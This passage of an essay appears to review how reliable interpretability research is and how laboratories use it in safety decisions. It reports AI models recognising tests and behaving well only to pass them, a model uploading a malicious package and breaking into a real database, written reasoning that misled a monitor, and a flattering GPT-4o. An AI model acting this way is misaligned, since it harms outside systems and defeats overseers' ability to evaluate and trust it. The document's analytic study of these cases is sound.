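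They show how to strengthen a vague idea in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it would give little evidence about whether they matter. A better version predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy especially on round objects, and by more when the neurons are more selective. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by combinations of neurons. If so, removing a combination should do more damage than removing single neurons.

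Both of these experiments remove something, so they mainly test what is necessary, although Leavitt and Morcos say that they separate what is necessary from what is sufficient. Even a failed prediction may be hard to interpret, because other parts of a network can take over from the ones removed, as the backup heads did in the circuit for choosing a name. A plan should therefore state whether unchanged accuracy would refute the hypothesis or lead to a search for backups.

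Researchers can explore freely and still confirm what they find if they keep the two stages separate. They might search for a circuit using half of their prompts and one version of a model, write down what they think it does, and test that description on the other half of the prompts and on a second version of the model. Jørgensen and Hansen did something similar when they tested their steering method on forums they had not used to tune it. Setting aside half the data can be expensive in neuroscience because of the price of each scan. Interpretability researchers can often generate more prompts almost for free, so they have less excuse for not setting some aside.

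The division could also help show whether unreliable claims come from publication incentives or from the difficulty of interpretability research. If a conference ran registered reports on interpretability and those reports had far fewer positive results than ordinary papers on the same questions, selection and flexible analysis would be likely causes of the difference. If the registered findings still did not hold on new models, researchers would have reason to blame the difficulty of the research.

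### What the dead salmon's brain teaches

Preregistration commits researchers to an analysis but does not ensure that the analysis is good. The researchers who scanned a dead salmon could have registered their whole procedure and still found activity in its brain. A scan divides the brain into small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. With 50,000 volumes and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 will seem to respond by chance. Neuroscientists needed a rule requiring every study to correct for the number of tests.

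*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* by Méloux and colleagues proposes that interpretability researchers report what they are trying to explain, how the result compares with null models, how uncertain it is and which rival explanations remain. The current version, which differs considerably from the first version in 2025, distinguishes four ways a study can fail: the estimate may be noisy, every explanation the method allows may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim.

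The framework treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a given activation. Its error is

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider and the measure *D*. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. Otherwise they should report all the explanations that tie.

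A network might have two components, A and B, that each copy the input, and give the correct output if either one works. A researcher who keeps only A finds that the network still answers correctly and reports A as the circuit. Another researcher does the same with B. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and equally small, so more data of the same kind can't settle which is right. Switching off each component is a better test. If A were the whole circuit, the network would break without it, but B keeps it working. The same happens in reverse, which rules out both explanations and leaves "either A or B". A rule requiring researchers to report such ties would catch cases where one of several equally good circuits is presented as the only one. Circuits found from resampled data also suggest that this problem is common.

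The null-model rule would have caught guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed for a random network. The appendix applies the rule to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The comparison measures what training the network added, so the other layers may still contain grammatical information, since a word's embedding already reveals much about its part of speech.

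A third experiment gave a more encouraging result. The researchers tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, so a successful probe on them would be poorly described as showing that "the model has a map". Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that, which suggests that training builds some representation of space.

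These checks need not take much computation. Twenty null models are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and some nulls, such as shuffled labels, require no new runs of the network. The rules require researchers to disclose how they chose their questions, but do not stop them from choosing ones that favour their preferred explanation. The paper also exempts exploratory work, so a team could avoid the requirements by calling its findings preliminary, as long as readers then treat them that way.

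### Stating causal assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from economics, where researchers who make a causal claim normally state the assumptions under which their data support it. A study of a job-training scheme, for example, might assume that people who joined it were otherwise similar to those who did not. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test or challenge them, and explain what would change if the assumptions were wrong.

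An audit of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), probes and related methods found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to support causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what must be true for the score to support it, and three more did so partly. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from the causal claim.

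Lin and Liu picked these papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the counts are not an estimate of how common the problem is. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated section in any. This result adds almost no evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

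Their main example is also somewhat unfair. They criticise Wang and colleagues' paper on the circuit for choosing a name because it never engaged with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. But the paper came out a year before that critique, and it reported backup heads and a failed test of completeness.

The rule could still catch mistakes, especially the inference from editing facts to locating them. Meng and colleagues would have had to state that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored only if edits elsewhere would fail. Stating this makes the test obvious, and Hase and colleagues eventually ran a version of it. The rule would help less with a noisy benchmark or a probe that responds to giveaway words. Researchers could also paste in the same list of assumptions every time, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, or describe their work as non-causal while still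 using verbs such as "encodes" that readers interpret causally.

### Reviews that never close

Assumptions can also fail after publication, when the paper is hard to change. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a platform for continuous review. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and half-finished results beside the claims they concern, and revise them at any time. Useful practices would develop into shared guidelines, which the community could also revise.

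Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. A platform could have shown readers the conflict sooner, but it probably would not have resolved the conflict, since that took a new study.

The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone refuted an assumption, software would lower the estimated probability of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. Unlike the other reforms, this would address cases where researchers keep building on a result after others have found a fault in it. For example, a paper that used two SAEBench measures six months after Chanin's audit would at least have carried a warning. However, a single probability could mislead readers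 by hiding disputes. Hugging Face's challenge recorded both a verification and a falsification for hundreds of claims.

Lan and colleagues recognise that checking other people's work brings little prestige. They propose a platform with public profiles that credit reviews, small corrections and partial replications, which researchers could use when applying for jobs, as programmers use their GitHub pages. This could work for the three-hour replications that researchers now post on Twitter, but only if employers and hiring committees value the profiles. The platform had no users when the proposal was published, and they plan to test interest through surveys and workshops.

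## Interpretability evidence in laboratories' safety decisions

Claims about closed models matter most to the companies that build them, because those companies have to decide what to release and when, and can't wait for other researchers to settle a dispute. They now base these decisions partly on evidence from inside the models.

### System cards and risk reports

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find which features affected the model's output. This goes further than looking at the texts that activate a feature, but it can't establish everything that a label like "guilt and shame" suggests.

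Interpretability had a clearer effect on the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Changing activations can also alter behaviour through side effects, so the 8% is not an exact measure of what the tests had missed, but it gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%.

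Risk reports cover a company's models more broadly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed exploratory interpretability and tests of a model's ability to sabotage work among its reasons for thinking that the model could not undermine such an assessment. An interpretability finding therefore usually supports one part of a long argument. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

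METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

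METR's review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not repeat any interpretability experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, although it made no redactions. If limited capabilities are the main reason to accept the rating, METR would probably have reached the same conclusion without any interpretability evidence. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and evidence about their goals will matter more.

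### A model that called the internet a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its later alignment assessment of the incidents is the best recent example of how a laboratory weighs interpretability evidence. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main repository for shared Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

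Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its activations. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation preceding a given word in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of explanation, though the explanation is sometimes made up. The table lists their results alongside those of other methods.

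| Method | What Anthropic compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence out of context | How often the model judged the output of its tools to be from a real system, in the original run and when shown each output alone | 1% and 79% |
| Edited transcript | How often the model wrote that the target might be real, before and after researchers added evidence that it was | About 11% and 88% |
| Same edited transcript | How often the model acted outside the test environment, before and after | About 45% both times |
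| Follow-up questions | How often the model admitted possible harm, normally and when told its answer was private | 13% and 27% |
| T-lens | How often activations resembled those before words like "perhaps", in control text and when the model called its environment simulated | 8.2% and 11.6% |
| NLA | How often explanations indicated that the environment was real when the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |

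Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. The first four rows provide most of the evidence for that conclusion. The model could recognise a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation, and stronger evidence changed what it wrote but not its actions. Only an explicit notice that it was on the public internet reliably stopped the original upload plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

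Anthropic called the interpretability results "inconclusive on their own" but thought they weakly suggested the model had doubts it did not write down. This caution seems right, because the T-lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points and the NLA count has no comparable control. The obvious control would be a run in which the environment really was simulated. If NLA explanations called that environment real just as often, the 19% would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

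A second NLA result has a similar weakness. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model had attacked real systems. When Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on in 210 of those 225. NLA explanations repeatedly described rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model acknowledged that its targets were real and stopped, but did not report how many such answers it checked. If they were the other 15 answers to this question, there was about a 50% chance of finding no rationalisation even if it was equally common in both groups. Discussing similar results for Mythos 5, Anthropic also notes that an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text the model was writing.

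Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet the written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Classifiers designed to block cyberattacks did better. Their probe scores flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents, even without the instructions that described the exercise. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during cybersecurity tests because they would block much of the intended work. Like Google's probes, the classifiers detect something people can also recognise in the text.

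The investigation led Anthropic to add similar scenarios to its tests before release. Anthropic also made outside checks easier by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and agreeing to give METR broad access to records and staff for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. In another incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. That incident has already been investigated twice, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and in an independent report by the institute that appeared alongside it. With a published transcript, outsiders can check how Anthropic interpreted the model's behaviour, but they would need access to the model itself to repeat the T-lens and NLA measurements.

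### What a clean result is worth

Investigators of an incident already know that something went wrong, but before a release, a laboratory may want to use a clean result as evidence that nothing will go wrong. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but as saying that "failure to do so tells us little". A simple calculation shows when this is true.

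Suppose 5% of models have a hidden flaw, and a test raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. After a clean result, the remaining risk is

P(flaw | clean) = 0.05 × (1 − s) / [0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.95 × 0.95]

where *s* is the share of flaws that the test catches. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are flawed and 9,500 are sound. The test passes 9,025 of the sound ones. If it catches 95% of flaws, it also passes 25 flawed models, so the risk after a clean result is 25/9,050, or about 0.3%. If it catches only half, it passes 250 flawed models, and the risk is 250/9,275, or 2.7%.

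| Share of flaws caught | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5% |

A clean result from a test that catches 20% of flaws provides almost no reassurance, since it lowers the estimated risk only from 5% to 4.2%. An alarm from the same test more than triples the estimated risk and would justify a closer look. In the last row, the test raises an alarm equally often for flawed and sound models, so neither result changes the estimate.

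A second test helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses. If two tests each catch half of all flaws independently, and neither finds any, the risk falls to 1.4%. If both miss the same flaws, the risk stays near 2.7%, where it was after the first test. Two tools that read the same activations may well miss the same flaws.

The share of flaws that audits catch is the hardest number to measure, because nobody has a large collection of models with known natural flaws. Laboratories can instead plant flaws and ask auditors to find them. In an early exercise at Anthropic, several teams found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools. But a method that catches only half of all flaws would still have about a 6% chance of finding four out of four planted ones, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Audits also have at least one known miss, since Anthropic says its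 pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the PyPI incident.

### Two laboratories change course

In their post of 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues also announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now takes a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a practical safety problem and measure progress on a related task that they can study today. They try simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team still allows purely exploratory work, but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test the findings.

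The team gave several reasons. Ambitious reverse-engineering, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Existing tools worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Models had also begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team regretted having judged SAEs in 2024 by how accurately they reconstructed activations, since nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. It learned more from practical tests, such as its comparison with linear probes. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

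Nanda and colleagues write that researchers can easily fool themselves. They describe months of SAE work spent improving a number whose meaning was unclear, and they do not blame conferences. This fits the view that the subject is difficult. But a team at a large company still has an interest in visible progress, and it can show progress with a number that improves with each new design.

Some readers objected to the new approach. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before the theories existed, so requiring a plan in advance might cause the field to miss its most important discoveries. This objection is serious for long-term research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on model internals will have to compete with methods that ignore internals and take fewer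 resources, so only projects that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. That concern applies less to tasks that require understanding, and Nanda and colleagues recommend one such task, finding a hidden goal that another team has trained into a model.

Anthropic made a similar move a year later but gave different reasons. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Its new priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less, and recent models support this concern. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than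 that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent incidents have also created a need for investigations that the public can follow.

Unlike DeepMind's team, which mostly explained what had not worked, Anthropic's mostly explained what it now needs. Its reasons make the reliability of interpretability tools more urgent. In the PyPI investigation, Anthropic trusted written reasoning more than interpretability, but it now expects written reasoning to become less informative. If that happens before the tools improve, investigators will have to rely more on evidence they currently call inconclusive.

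### J-space and its corrections

Anthropic's "J-space" paper of July 2026 introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a new method for reading concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers but does not write down. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each of a network's later values would change if each earlier value changed slightly. It extends the gradient used in a saliency map from one output to many. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear translation for each layer.

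The averaging turned out to be a weakness because some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, as Anthropic reported in its October research notes. For example, if one derivative is 1 at nine positions and 31 at a tenth, the average is 4, which represents none of them. An improved version, J++, groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. J++ also includes a correction from the R-lens, a variant published on LessWrong. In Anthropic's tests, J++ was more reliable than either earlier lens at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

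None of this independently replicates the July result. Lindsey, who co-wrote the J++ post, leads work at Anthropic, and the team warns in the notes, as it usually does, that the results are preliminary. The correction also leaves unclear which earlier readouts depended on noisy positions. However, Anthropic released its code and fitted lenses, and a public demonstration runs on an open Qwen model, so other researchers can test the method without access to Claude. A convincing test would fix the expected concepts in advance, compare the readouts with those from a network with random weights, and check whether changing a concept inside the model changes its answer. Success on Qwen would support the method but not confirm every claim about Claude.

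### Publicity, money and lost caveats

A laboratory that publishes on its own site avoids reviewers but still faces incentives. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin describes enormous hype around mechanistic interpretability, which grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

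These interests partly conflict. A company also gains from a reputation for finding problems that others miss, and Anthropic's account of the PyPI incident was unflattering to its own product. The larger problem is that a company decides which experiments on a closed model to publish. Outsiders cannot count the analyses that found nothing, so severe publication bias could go undetected.

Caveats can also disappear after publication. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem of AI. Stephen Casper and Nanda have both discussed this statement. No research result supported it, and one of the best-known findings of that year came from a language model with a single layer. The statement mattered because lawmakers were considering safety rules, which are unnecessary for a problem that has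 been solved. Researchers could not have prevented it just by adding caveats to their papers, since a firm with a stake in the outcome can ignore caveats.

Both critics and supporters of interpretability have made overstated claims. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Google DeepMind had announced it was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. The team had deprioritised research on SAEs specifically, as Hendrycks and Hiscott acknowledge later in the article. They also write that saliency maps in general failed the randomisation test, although the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed it. Among supporters, Amodei writes in his essay that researchers can now trace the thoughts of a neural network, but a few pages earlier he says they have found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what are probably millions.

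In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its tools "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, and that it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A summary that left out "weakly" and the second finding could easily give the impression that the model knew the truth and lied.

### How far to rely on the field

Amodei expects interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He compares it to an MRI scan. A laboratory would examine a model for a wide range of problems, treat them through training and scan it again. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worries that powerful AI may arrive first, so he wants more researchers, rules that require companies to disclose how they test models, and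 export controls to give interpretability more time to develop. But he opposes making such scans compulsory yet, because nobody knows what a law should require.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the central goal of mechanistic interpretability is probably out of reach. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. If someone could, the model itself could probably be much simpler. A summary would also lose the rare cases where dangerous failures are most likely. They point to a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They would spend less on mechanistic work and more on representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them directly. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so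 they too have a stake in the comparison.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is strong against attempts to explain a model completely. It is weaker against attempts to answer one question, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because that does not require a complete explanation. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which came after their article, counts against the claim that the field has produced almost nothing. But that work used a simple direction in the activations and a very incomplete understanding of the model, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to reverse engineering.

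Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a position between these two. Potts answers the argument from complexity by saying that neural networks are closed systems built by people, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. Interpretability has also helped to improve models, for example by revealing the limits of early methods for representing word order. However, Potts could not name a success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, OpenAI's staff and users noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals contributed.

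If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large, varied teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working. The fall to 0% on Sonnet 4.5's tests, a month after Potts wrote, was an early example of a behavioural test that had stopped working. It makes long-term investment in interpretability look more urgent, but behavioural testing still comes first. In the PyPI case, too, experiments on behaviour gave clearer answers than tools that read activations.

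The audit that missed the severity of Mythos 5's misalignment suggests that Anthropic had not reached Amodei's 2027 goal by mid-2026, although one failure cannot show how many problems the company's tools would catch. Anthropic could provide better evidence by having outsiders plant flaws in a range of models and publishing how many its auditors found and missed, with and without interpretability tools.
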